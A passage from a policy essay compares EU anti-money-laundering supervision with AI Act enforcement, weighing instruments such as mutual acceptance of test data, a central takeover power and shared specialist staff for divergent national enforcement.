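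This and the Danske case helped persuade the EU to create a central Anti-Money Laundering Authority in Frankfurt, which started work in July 2025. It will choose about 40 high-risk financial companies or groups in 2027 and supervise them directly from 2028. National authorities will continue to supervise the rest under its oversight. It took ten years from the end of the Danske flows to open the authority, and there are no results yet.

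The AI Act already centralises supervision of frontier models, which are the closest equivalent to large banks. But the AI Office lacks the ECB's power to take over a case that a national authority is handling badly. If the Danish authority ignored complaints about the hiring tool for two years, the AI Office couldn't simply take over the case, because the Danish firm didn't develop the model. A takeover power would fix that, but an office with about 40 people working on AI safety could use it only rarely. The Act also has no equivalent of the fees that fund bank supervision, so every additional case would compete for money from the EU budget.

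### Matching the instrument to the problem

Each of these instruments acts on a particular cause of divergence and leaves others alone.

| Problem | What would help | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| A country plans a test that the shared law doesn't allow | Advance notice, or a ceiling | More staff for national authorities |
| Several authorities pay for the same model test | Mutual acceptance of data | A ceiling on state or national laws |
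| An authority has powers but rarely uses them | Independent peer review, a second enforcer or a central takeover | Identical legal texts |
| An authority has too few specialists | Shared staff, fees or central supervision | Common tests on their own |
| Developers answer to different rules on different continents | An international agreement with agreed thresholds | Central supervision within the EU |

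Common tests and mutual acceptance of test results both depend on authorities having technical staff. A common test for discrimination in hiring tools would be of little use to an authority whose only AI expert is a lawyer, because someone has to run the test, notice when it has gone wrong and argue with the company about the result. Mutual acceptance would let that authority use Danish data instead, but it would still need someone who could tell whether the Danish tests covered the same version of the tool.

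Banning countries from adding their own rules would not reduce unequal enforcement unless another body also reviewed the national authorities' case files or had the right to act in their place.

Authorities can also share staff without creating a new institution. The AI Act lets national authorities and the Commission jointly investigate high-risk systems that present a serious risk in two or more countries. The AI Office co-ordinates these investigations. A Danish statistician, a Dutch security expert and an Irish lawyer could examine the hiring tool together. Each government would keep its powers but would have to lend a specialist it can barely spare.
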